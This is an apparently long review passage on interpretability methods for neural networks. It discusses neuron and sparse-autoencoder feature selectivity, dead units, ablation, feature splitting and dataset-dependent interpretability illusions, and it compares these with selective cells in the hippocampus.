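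Recent surveys of language models score neurons automatically, but their counts depend on a cut-off. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) counted neurons specific to individual languages in Llama 3.1, keeping the top 1 to 5 percent.

| Language | Neurons at 1% | Neurons at 3% | Neurons at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 3,723 | 5,687 |
| Maltese | 617 | 2,687 | 5,043 |
| Chinese | 681 | 1,564 | 2,286 |
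| French | 269 | 988 | 1,786 |

Tibetan has the most neurons at every cut-off, but the order of Chinese and Maltese depends on the cut-off, even when every neuron is recorded. Chinese has slightly more neurons than Maltese at the strictest cut-off and fewer than half as many at the loosest.

Full access includes a network's weights, so researchers can survey neurons without running the network on any input. They can calculate from the weights how much a neuron raises or lowers the score of each word in the model's vocabulary. If the neuron strongly promotes a few words and barely affects the others, these numbers have high kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outliers are. Dravid and colleagues use kurtosis as a stand-in for monosemanticity in language models.

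*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tested this measure, kurtosis, on neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 percent in OLMo-7B. The difference is clear, but among 10,000 random neurons, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B and 500 in OLMo-7B would still score above the median concept neuron. High kurtosis is therefore weak evidence that a particular neuron stands for one concept. The measure also describes what a neuron makes the model more likely to write, which may differ from what activates the neuron.

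### Testing the full range of activations

Because top-activating examples can mislead, Anthropic tested features at every level of activation in its 2023 study of a small language model. One feature responds to Arabic script, which a computer can identify without human judgement. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training data but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises from 25 percent when the feature is barely active to 98 percent at high activations.

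The researchers also found a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activity and the presence of Arabic script over 40 million tokens. Some of the misses have an explanation, such as those on the Arabic prefix "al-", where the feature often stays inactive but another Arabic feature responds.

Anthropic chose this feature because it was easy to check, so it is weak evidence about typical features. For a broader test, one of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from across the range. The researcher scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The team considered any score above 8 quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant the researcher could not guess what the unit represented.

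*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post about the 2024 study, points out that equal intervals can still mislead because they don't show how many activations fall into each one. Suppose that 90 percent of a feature's activations are in the lowest interval, where a quarter of them fit the label, and that 98 percent fit in each of the other ten intervals. The average over the intervals is 91 percent, but only 32 percent of all activations fit the label. This problem doesn't affect the 81 percent figure for the Arabic feature, which covers all its activations. The post proposes adding the share of activations in each interval to the published examples.

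Anthropic's researchers respond to concerns about weak activations by arguing that strong ones affect the model's output more. In their one-layer model from 2023, the effect is roughly proportional to the activation. They acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument for larger models.

In a further check that would be impossible in a human brain, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained a new autoencoder on the result. Many of the new features responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. The original model's features must therefore reflect something it learned, not just patterns in the text.

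The team also trained a second model from a different random starting point and looked for each feature's closest match in the second model. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. The comparison favours features somewhat, because each had up to 4,096 possible matches while each neuron had 512. But a high correlation over 40 million tokens is very unlikely to arise by chance.

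### Switching units off and forcing them on

Researchers can test whether a network uses a unit's response by ablating the unit, which means setting its activation to zero, and measuring how the output changes. They can also hold the activation at a high value for inputs that would normally leave the unit inactive.

Both tests provide a partly independent check on a feature's label. A sparse autoencoder learns from the activations at one point in a model, not from their later effects. If a feature activates on Arabic text and also makes the model write Arabic, the second result did not come from the data used to find the feature.

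Anthropic found this pattern. Switching off the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. In a wider test, a language model read descriptions of features and neurons, then predicted which tokens each one makes more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The 2024 study extended these tests to a much larger model. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature that responds to errors in computer code, such as a misspelled variable or division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. When they forced the feature on while the model processed correct code, its output indicated an error that did not exist. When they set the feature to a strongly negative value while the model processed faulty code, it gave the output that the correct code would have produced.

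Researchers have used similar tests on vision systems. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that changing the activity of selected neurons can remove concepts from image captions. OpenAI found a finance neuron in CLIP that responds to both piggy banks and the text "$$$", and made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding that text to the image. This is a weaker test than setting the neuron's value directly, because the text also affects other neurons.

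Forced activation can exaggerate a unit's role. In the best-known example from the 2024 study, the researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows the effect of an extreme value that the network never reaches on its own.

Ablation can also have the opposite problem and make an important unit look useless. Suppose three units each add 1 to a network's score for "butterfly", and the network answers "butterfly" if the score is at least 2. Removing any one unit leaves a score of 2, so the answer does not change. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would conclude that none matters, although removing any two would change the answer.

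Testing groups of units solves this problem only in small networks. Even if researchers can read every unit, they can't test every combination in a network with 10,000 units, which has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three.

Earlier ablation results conflict, and duplication may be one reason. *Selectivity considered harmful* reviews several of them. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with more selective units did no better on new images, and often did worse. Amjad and colleagues got a similar result when they removed single units, but removing many together suggested that selective units help. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a selective unit reduced accuracy for some classes, though not always for the class the unit preferred. Accuracy for other classes sometimes rose enough to hide this loss in the overall score.

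### Networks trained to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos objected that ablation tests only networks that have already learned to rely on their units. It cannot show whether a network needs selective units in the first place. They therefore changed how selective the units became during training, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

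Selectivity here is the class-conditional measure from the previous section, calculated for the class that activates a unit most. A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting.

They trained their main network, an image classifier called ResNet18, on the Tiny ImageNet dataset. With no added term, its units had an average selectivity of 0.35 and it classified 51.6 percent of test images correctly. An α of −1 reduced selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6 percent. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Only stronger penalties reduced accuracy below that level.

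Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest α tested, and at an α of 5 accuracy fell to about 25 percent. In a second network, ResNet20, which classified images into ten categories, the researchers cut selectivity by a factor of 20 and lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy.

These results could mislead if the network had moved its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combination in each layer. It generally also became less selective as the penalty increased. In the last two layers, however, its selectivity hardly changed, so information about the classes remained easy to find there in combinations of units.

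Rewarding selectivity might instead have harmed accuracy by leaving many units dead. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment on ResNet20 with a type of unit that cannot die. The dead units disappeared, but accuracy still fell sharply.

These experiments show that an image classifier can do well with few class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. The experiments also measured selectivity only for classes, so they do not rule out a need for units that detect a part or a texture.

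### Neurons, directions or learned features

The cell is a natural unit for neuroscientists to count, even if their electrodes miss most cells. Researchers with full access to a network must still choose whether to count neurons, directions or learned features, and the number of units they find for a concept depends on that choice.

One advantage of neurons is that the network's design fixes their number. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for using them. It scored neurons by the area under the curve, the same measure used to test the Jennifer Aniston cell. One neuron whose description lists "largest" and "biggest" got a perfect score for the concept of size. Another responds to words for "cold" in both German and Spanish. However, such concept neurons were less common than other kinds.

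Many neurons are polysemantic, and superposition is not the only reason. Anthropic gives an example with four equally common contexts, each followed by its own word, and one neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron responds to a single context, the network predicts the word correctly in that context and has to guess among three words in the others. Its average training loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two contexts, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the example involves no superposition.

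A direction can represent a concept that no single neuron does, such as San Francisco in CLIP. But a researcher can try an unlimited number of directions, and every neuron is also a direction, so the most selective direction will always be at least as selective as the most selective neuron. Leavitt and Morcos found that their best direction was consistently more selective than the units, and noted that they expected this from such a search. This is a clear case where searching more candidates can inflate selectivity.

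Sparse autoencoders limit the search to a fixed number of features, which the researcher chooses. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the same activations. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones, a pattern Anthropic calls feature splitting.

Splitting also changes the response fraction. If a feature that responds to one token in 100,000 splits into eleven features that share those tokens equally, each responds to one token in 1.1 million. The features then look eleven times as selective, even though the model has not changed.

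Training data affects which concepts get a feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest autoencoder. The more often a concept appeared in the training text, the more likely it was to have a feature. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that were ever active. By this rule, finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would require about a billion such features.

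An autoencoder that is too small creates a new form of missed-cell bias, because it has no feature for a rare concept and no choice of test inputs can reveal one. In a brain, a cell that responds only to a rare person exists even if the experimenter never shows that person's picture. The model may still represent the rare concept through several broader features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

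Anthropic's 2023 study suggested that the number of features might matter less than it seems, because a model has an ideal set of features that a small autoencoder summarizes coarsely. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders approach such a set, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. When they moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, some carried information that the smaller one lacked, so the smaller set was incomplete. They then trained another autoencoder on the features themselves. Many features of a large autoencoder broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so the larger set did not consist of basic units either. They recommend either looking for basic units with other methods or choosing an autoencoder size that suits the task.

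## Whether units that never respond are dead or untested

Researchers can record every unit in a network and still not know why some never respond. A silent unit may be unable to respond, or the test may have left out the input that activates it. Recording every unit therefore does not eliminate missed-cell bias, and the size of that bias depends on how many inputs the researchers try and how they choose them.

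### What silence rules out

In Magyar and Collins's fit to hippocampal data, most cells respond to about 0.1 percent of pictures. Such a cell has a 91 percent chance (0.999^97) of staying silent through a session of 97 pictures.

More generally, a unit with response fraction a has a (1 − a)^n chance of giving no response to n independent inputs. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the largest response fraction that is still reasonably compatible with silence:

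a = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a unit doesn't respond in n trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its response fraction is below about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 100 pictures without a response, the bound is 3 percent, which still allows the cell to respond to about 300 of 10,000 things. After ten million tokens, the bound is 0.00003 percent, or one token in 3.3 million.

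The second bound requires ten million independent draws, but tokens from the same document are not independent. Suppose every document has 1,000 tokens, and a unit responds only in documents about beekeeping, to 100 tokens in each. Ten million tokens are only 10,000 documents. If the unit never responds in them, this shows only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 documents are about beekeeping. The unit could still respond to up to 0.003 percent of tokens, which is 100 times the original bound.

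A narrow dataset weakens the bound further, because the bound applies only to the kind of text sampled. For example, a unit that responds only to Tibetan would not respond to any amount of English text.

### Silent neurons in the OPT models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for dead neurons in OPT, Meta's family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT neurons use ReLU, so an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of neurons did not activate on any of the more than 20 million tokens tested. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

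Even if all 20 million tokens were independent, the upper bound on a silent neuron's activation rate would be one token in 6.7 million. OPT's training data contained 180 billion tokens, so a neuron just below the bound could have activated almost 27,000 times during training. Voita and colleagues accept that the silent neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data.

Their other results make this plausible. They found 5,351 neurons in the largest model that detect particular tokens, usually variants of one word. One responds to "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. To qualify, a neuron had to activate at least 95 percent of the times its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95 percent of its activations. If common words have such neurons, rarer words may have them too. A token that occurs once in 100 million tokens has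 an 82 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of 20 million.

But the 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. It rescales its activations at a different point than the other models do, so whether a network has dead neurons depends partly on its design, not only on how rare patterns are in text.

Some OPT neurons activate only at the first few token positions in a text, whatever the text contains. A researcher who skipped those positions would count these neurons as dead, no matter how many texts they sampled.

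A network's weights are sometimes enough to show that a neuron is dead, without any test inputs. Before ReLU, a neuron computes w·x + b, where x is its input and w and b are learned numbers. In most OPT models, the rescaling step gives x a nearly fixed length L (once w and b absorb the step's own learned numbers), so w·x cannot exceed |w|L. If |w|L + b is negative, no text can activate the neuron. If it is positive, some value of x would activate the neuron, but there may be no text that produces that value.

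### Why autoencoder features die

A dead feature in a sparse autoencoder is different, because the autoencoder is the researcher's tool, not part of the model under study. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with identical settings on many models. Almost no features were dead for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but 72 percent were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

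They traced the difference to activations that are large and nearly constant across inputs. If μ is the model's average activation, the value that a feature computes before its threshold has two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The first part is the same for every input. If it is negative enough, no input can lift the total above zero. Let γ be the length of μ divided by the typical size of the variation around it. The expected share of features that are dead for this reason when training begins is

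Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about how many standard deviations the most extreme of N test inputs reaches. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26. The share is close to zero when γ is 1, and 39 percent when γ is 15, roughly its value for AlphaFold3.

With ten million inputs, C rises to 5.2 and the share falls only to 36 percent. Testing a hundred times as many inputs would therefore find activity in few of these features. The formula slightly overestimates the number of dead features in some real models because their activations include more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

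Many autoencoders keep only the k largest features for each input and set the rest to zero, so a feature can also be dead because at least k others are always larger. Together, the two causes left 98 percent of autoencoder features for AlphaFold3 dead when training began. Subtracting μ from the activations reduced this to less than 5 percent. For the protein model ESM3, an autoencoder trained with the same correction recovered more biological concepts than an uncorrected one with four times as many features. The dead features were wasted capacity. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without any for every language model they tried.

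The number of inactive features also depends on k. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on one small language model and counted how many features activated at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. The share was 97.3 percent with k at 64, 89.4 percent at 128 and 21.4 percent at 256. The language model was the same throughout, so its concepts cannot explain the difference.

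### Rare features that researchers count as dead

Studies use very different criteria to separate dead features from rare ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, suggests that features active on less than 0.01 percent of inputs may count as dead, although it advises adapting the threshold. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) counts a feature as dead only if it has been absent from the top k for the past 5 million inputs. The table also includes two filters that exclude rare features without classifying them as dead.

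| Source | Requirement to keep a feature | Approximate lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | Active on 0.01% of inputs | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lim and colleagues | 100 activations in 1.31 million tokens | 1 in 13,000 |
| Tian and colleagues | 15 active excerpts in 2 million tokens | 1 in 130,000 |
| *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* | One activation in 5 million inputs | 1 in 5 million |

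A fixed percentage cutoff for calling a feature dead becomes harder to defend as autoencoders grow. If an autoencoder has a million features and 64 are active for each token, the average feature is active on 0.0064 percent of tokens, so a 0.01 percent cutoff would classify it as dead.

Rare features can be very informative. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised diaphragm that was active on 159 of 500,000 samples, or 0.03 percent. Its description had an F1 score of 0.97. In a random set of 100 samples, there would be a 97 percent chance that none activated this feature. The study found no correlation between how often a feature activates and how interpretable it is.

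Other evidence suggests that rarer features tend to be less meaningful. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95 percent of the other autoencoders, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 percent. Unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words, while stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

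Removing unstable features also changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, to allow for the unstable features' lower activity. But the unstable features were not pure noise, because together they covered much the same region of the model's activations in different autoencoders, although each autoencoder divided that region differently.

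This does not justify discarding rare features, since the two groups differ in frequency by a factor of only 2.4. Lim and colleagues found that frequency alone separated stable from unstable features with an area under the curve of 0.61, where guessing would score 0.5. A combination of six measures scored 0.87. Neither result applies to the rarest features, because they had already excluded features with fewer than 100 activations.

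### Filters that remove quiet neurons

Some methods for finding concept-specific neurons in language models discard inactive units before ranking the rest, much as neuroscientists have often reported only the cells that responded.

*Language Arithmetics* measured how often each neuron activates in each of 21 languages, rescaled the 21 rates to add up to 1, and calculated their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

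The entropy is 0 if a neuron activates in only one language and 3.0 if it activates equally often in all of them. Neurons with the lowest entropy count as language-specific. Before the ranking, the method removes every neuron whose activity does not exceed the 95th percentile of all measured values in any language.

Suppose this cut-off is 50 percent. A neuron that activates on 0.5 percent of Tibetan tokens and on nothing else is perfectly selective, with an entropy of 0, but the filter removes it. A neuron that activates on 60 percent of Tibetan tokens and 5 percent of tokens in every other language is much less selective, with an entropy of 2.5, but it stays in the ranking. The count of 1,492 Tibetan neurons in Llama 3.1 therefore covers only neurons that are both selective and frequently active.

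The percentile does not show how many neurons the filter removes. Each neuron has 21 rates, so the top 5 percent of rates could come from 5 percent of the neurons or from all of them.

The filter does prevent some inflation. If 100,000 neurons each activated on just three random tokens, about 227 of them would activate in only one language by chance and score a perfect 0. But requiring a minimum number of activations would also solve this problem, and it would discard fewer selective neurons. The neuron that activates on 0.5 percent of Tibetan tokens would activate 50,000 times in ten million of them, far too often for its selectivity to be an accident.

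Discarding quiet neurons makes more sense when the aim is to control a model, as in *Language Arithmetics*. A neuron that activates on one Tibetan token in 200 probably contributes little to most Tibetan sentences. But the same filter would bias any estimate of how many selective neurons a model has.

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, adapted the entropy method to find neurons linked to stereotypes about gender, age, religion and four other characteristics. They removed neurons with low activation rates for every type of text, reasoning that inactive neurons were unlikely candidates. They also tried a method that estimates how much each neuron widens the gap in probability between a more stereotyped answer and a less stereotyped one.

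Switching off the neurons found by the entropy method reduced measured bias by 1 to 20 percent in three models, compared with 22 to 85 percent for the second method. The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the filter, because the two methods also rank neurons differently. The second method multiplies each neuron's estimated effect by its activation on the test prompts, so a neuron with zero activation on every prompt scores zero. Neither method would find a neuron that responds only to a stereotype missing from the prompts.

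Some neurons counted as inactive respond with negative activations. The entropy method treats a neuron as active only when its activation is positive, but Llama 3.1's activation function, which is smoother than ReLU, also produces negative values. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared each neuron's full range of activations across seven languages and found neurons whose negative values distinguish English from the other languages.

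Replacing the activations of the selected English neurons with their average for the other languages made Llama 3.1 much worse at predicting English text. The same test on the English neurons chosen by two entropy methods had no measurable effect. Rolls made a similar point about monkey cells that fire below their usual rate.

### Whether the two-population model transfers

Applying the two-population model of Magyar and Collins to a network would require assumptions similar to those they made for the brain.

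| Assumption | Situation in a network |
|---|---|
| Inputs are a random sample | Researchers can ensure this, for example by taking one token from each document |
| A clear threshold separates responses from silence | Zero is a natural threshold for ReLU neurons and autoencoder features, though many weak activations may lie just above it; other neurons often have no natural threshold |
| Response fractions stay constant | True once training ends |
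| Units respond independently | False for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features |
| Inputs belong to one stable class | Doubtful for ordinary text |

The failure of independence makes the usual margins of error wrong, but the expected counts remain correct. A more serious problem is that the researcher sets the average response fraction in such an autoencoder. If 64 of 8,192 features are active for each token, the average must be 0.78 percent, whatever the model represents.

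Ordinary text causes a more basic difficulty because some words are much more common than others. In the brain recordings, each person or landmark counts once, however often the patient sees it in daily life. In text, a neuron that detects "the" might respond to several percent of tokens, while one that detects a rare surname might respond to one in ten million. Each detects a single word, but the two-population model would put the first in the less selective population and the second in the highly selective one, so the populations would partly reflect word frequency. Researchers could avoid this by using a list of distinct people and things and inserting each name once into the same template sentence.

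We also have less reason to expect distinct populations in a network. Magyar and Collins were partly motivated by calculations that a brain cell transmits information with the least energy if it responds to a few percent of inputs. But a standard computer chip uses about the same energy whether or not an artificial neuron's activation is zero.

A network would nevertheless allow a direct test of the model:

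1. Draw 100 inputs at random and count how many of them activate each unit.
2. Fit the two-population model to those counts.
3. Measure every unit's response fraction on millions of further inputs.
4. Compare the measured fractions with the fit, then repeat with other sets of 100 inputs to see how much the fit varies.

Magyar and Collins show why the third step would be so informative. The relative error in one unit's measured response fraction is about 1/√(aS), where a is the true response fraction and S is the number of inputs. If the true fraction is 0.1 percent, the error is more than three times that fraction after 97 inputs, but only 1 percent of it after ten million.

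The hippocampal recordings leave open whether the highly selective cells all respond to about 0.1 percent of pictures, or half respond to 0.2 percent and half never respond. The test could also settle this question. If half the units in a network never respond, ten million inputs would produce about 20,000 responses from each of the other units. Neither Voita and colleagues nor Dravid and colleagues fitted such a model, although both recorded neurons on millions of tokens.

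### Neurons that match across models

Dravid and colleagues ran the same ten million tokens through pairs of separately trained language models and measured the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron. For vision models, they used 50,000 generated images.

Larger models had more matched neurons, but a smaller share of their neurons matched. In one comparison of models that differed only in their random starting point, 517 of 3,072 neurons (17 percent) matched in the smallest model and 5,178 of 98,304 (5 percent) matched in the largest. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

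The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the others did not. In language models, the average kurtosis of the matched neurons' effects on the vocabulary rose, and the average for the others stayed near zero. In vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron shared one visual feature. The proportion of neurons that passed this test rose with model size for matched neurons and fell for the others.

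This split differs from the one Magyar and Collins found in the hippocampus, where most cells are highly selective. In the networks, selective neurons are the minority. Magyar and Collins inferred their groups from response fractions, whereas Dravid and colleagues grouped neurons by whether they matched and then measured selectivity in other ways. A neuron can promote only a few words and still be active on a large share of tokens.

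Matching can also miss neurons that rarely or never activate. A neuron that never activates has no variation to correlate, so it is always counted as unmatched, and one that activates only a few times may be hard to match reliably. Larger OPT models have more dead neurons, which may explain some of the decline in the matched share for that family.

Dravid and colleagues explain the split with a model in which a network can give only a limited number of features their own neurons. The most useful features, which are often the most common, get their own neurons, and the rest stay in superposition. If a feature's importance falls with its rank r as r^(−β), the number of features with their own neuron grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β of about 1.4 to 2.

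On this account, a rare concept usually has no silent neuron of its own, because the network spreads it over neurons that also respond to other things. Voita and colleagues suggested instead that silent neurons might be reserved for rare patterns. Both could be right about different parts of a network. The dead OPT neurons are in the early layers, where Voita and colleagues expect simple patterns, such as individual words, and few enough of them that many have their own neuron. They think later layers have far more concepts to represent than neurons, and they found no dead neurons there.

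## Whether the chosen inputs show what a unit responds to

The choice of inputs determines which units stay silent and affects what the responding units seem to represent. Collins and Jin illustrate the second effect with three hypothetical cells. In a screening session, one cell responds only to Brad Pitt, another only to Jennifer Aniston and a third only to Halle Berry. If the patient can recognise 10,000 people, each cell responds to 0.01 percent of them. The experimenters then build a testing session from equal numbers of pictures of these three actors. Each cell now responds to a third of the pictures, although the cells have not changed.

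A recording session needs only different pictures of one person, and pictures of other people for comparison, to show that a cell is invariant. If the Jennifer Aniston cell responds to every new photograph of her and to none of Brad Pitt or Halle Berry, its response does not depend on the details of one photograph.

But the session cannot measure how rare the response is, because the figure of one third comes from the number of actors in the set. If a cell responds to Aniston and 99 others among the 10,000 people, there is a 98 percent chance (0.99²) that it responds to neither Pitt nor Berry, which would produce the same results. Collins and Jin therefore left the 2005 testing sessions out of their estimates. Each session covered about 14 people and things, so a cell specific to one of them would respond to about 7 percent of the pictures, however many people the patient knew.

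A small set of inputs can make a distributed code look like a code with one cell per person. Collins and Jin describe a memory model by the physicist John Hopfield with 1,000 units in 50 groups of 20. Each group stands for a property, such as a person's name, and each unit in it stands for one possible value. Every person activates one unit per group, so a unit responds to 5 percent of people. If a researcher showed the model ten people, 79 percent of the units that responded would respond to exactly one of them. Each of those units would seem to stand for one person, but it would actually stand for a name or some other property that many people share. With 100 people, only 3 percent of the units that responded would respond to exactly one person.

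### Concepts missing from a contrast set

Searches for concepts in networks often test units on a limited set of inputs. Harada and Hamada compared statements about five personality traits, so a unit that responded to all the extraversion statements and no others would respond to a fifth of the questionnaire. This comparison cannot show whether the unit also responds to recipes or weather forecasts. It also cannot show whether the unit responds to extraversion or just to any mention of parties and crowds.

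*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested how often this second problem occurs. It compared texts that reason through a problem step by step with ordinary web text, and kept the 100 features that best separated the two. For each feature, it then inserted a few of the words that activated the feature most strongly into the web text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90 percent of the features became more active. These figures include weak effects and use each feature's strongest result across several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, 23 to 66 percent of the features showed a large effect.

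The researchers then examined 248 features that had not responded to inserted words. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to guess what each feature detected and to write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half of its previous maximum. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the meaning but reduced the activation to less than 5 percent of that maximum. No feature passed this test, and many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

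This test is very strict because the model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. A feature that tracked reasoning in most ordinary texts could still fail. The researchers acknowledge that the result also leaves open whether a model represents reasoning across many features at once.

They offer a mathematical reason to expect autoencoders to find words rather than reasoning. Suppose that reasoning texts share one cue, such as the word "wait", and otherwise vary in many ways. The model's activation is then

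h = a v₁ + b g,

where v₁ is the direction for the cue and g varies at random over k − 1 other directions. The penalty on active features subtracts a fixed amount from each feature and sets any that would fall below zero in size to zero. If a and b are both 1 and there are 100 other directions, the cue has a strength of 1 but each of the other directions typically has a strength of only 0.1. A penalty that subtracts 0.3 leaves the cue at 0.7 and removes more than 99.9 percent of the squared strength of everything else. The calculation assumes that the autoencoder already has a feature for each direction, so it explains how a feature for reasoning could lose out but does not prove that this happens in trained autoencoders.

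### The extreme end of a unit's range

Top-activating examples leave out most of a unit's responses. If a feature is active on 0.1 percent of 10 million tokens, its 20 strongest examples make up 0.2 percent of its activations. All 20 can fit a label that doesn't fit the other 99.8 percent.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), images generated to weakly activate one feature of a vision model show green surfaces and painted lines, as on a tennis court, often without a ball. At higher activations, every image has a clear tennis ball and the background varies more. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would call this a tennis ball feature. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, where different concepts tend to activate the same neuron within different ranges.

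*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared ways of choosing the examples that a language model is given when it labels a feature. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, labels scored significantly better when the examples came from the whole range of activations than when they came only from the top.

Some evaluations still use only the extremes. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people read a description of each feature and chose which of two texts would activate it, when one activated it strongly and the other did not activate it. The description "tennis ball" would do well on such a test, although it misses the empty courts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a better design. A language model writes each description from up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. A second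 model then predicts activity on up to 50 active examples from all four quarters and 50 random inactive ones.

### Units whose meaning changes with the dataset

Even a consistent pattern among the top examples may depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the 768 numbers that Google's language model BERT computes for each sentence in its final layer, treating each number as a neuron. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, its top sentences described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

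To see how common this was, two people looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80 percent), compared with 4 of 29 random sets (14 percent). Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

They also tried 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers. Both people found a pattern for 27 of them (82 percent). So a clear pattern in a neuron's ten top sentences is no evidence that the neuron is more meaningful than a random mixture.

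Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT represents similar sentences with similar numbers, and each dataset occupies its own region of the resulting space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together and similar in content, even if the direction itself represents nothing. A different dataset has different sentences at its edge, so the same direction appears to have a different meaning.

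Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. They counted a trend if a word's frequency rose at every step from the lowest group to the highest, or fell at every step, which would happen by chance 1.7 percent of the time. Within single datasets, 23 to 30 percent of neuron and word pairs had a trend, but only 1.9 percent had one in all four datasets, compared with about 0.5 percent if trends in different datasets were unrelated.

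Combining the datasets might not have solved the problem. The top ten sentences from any two datasets had overlapping activation ranges only 38 percent of the time. Otherwise, the combined top ten would all have come from one dataset, and the other's pattern would have disappeared. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion, partly because its top examples came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

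These results may not apply to sparse autoencoders, whose features are inactive for most inputs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 autoencoder features per experiment in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used four datasets, each with 10,000 text excerpts of 32 tokens. In both of their tests, a language model reads a feature's description. It then predicts either the feature's activation on each token ("simulation") or which excerpts activate the feature ("detection"). The table gives the reliability of the scores, which is 1 if all differences in score reflect stable differences between features and about 0 if none do.

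| What the researchers changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The random draw of examples from one dataset | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

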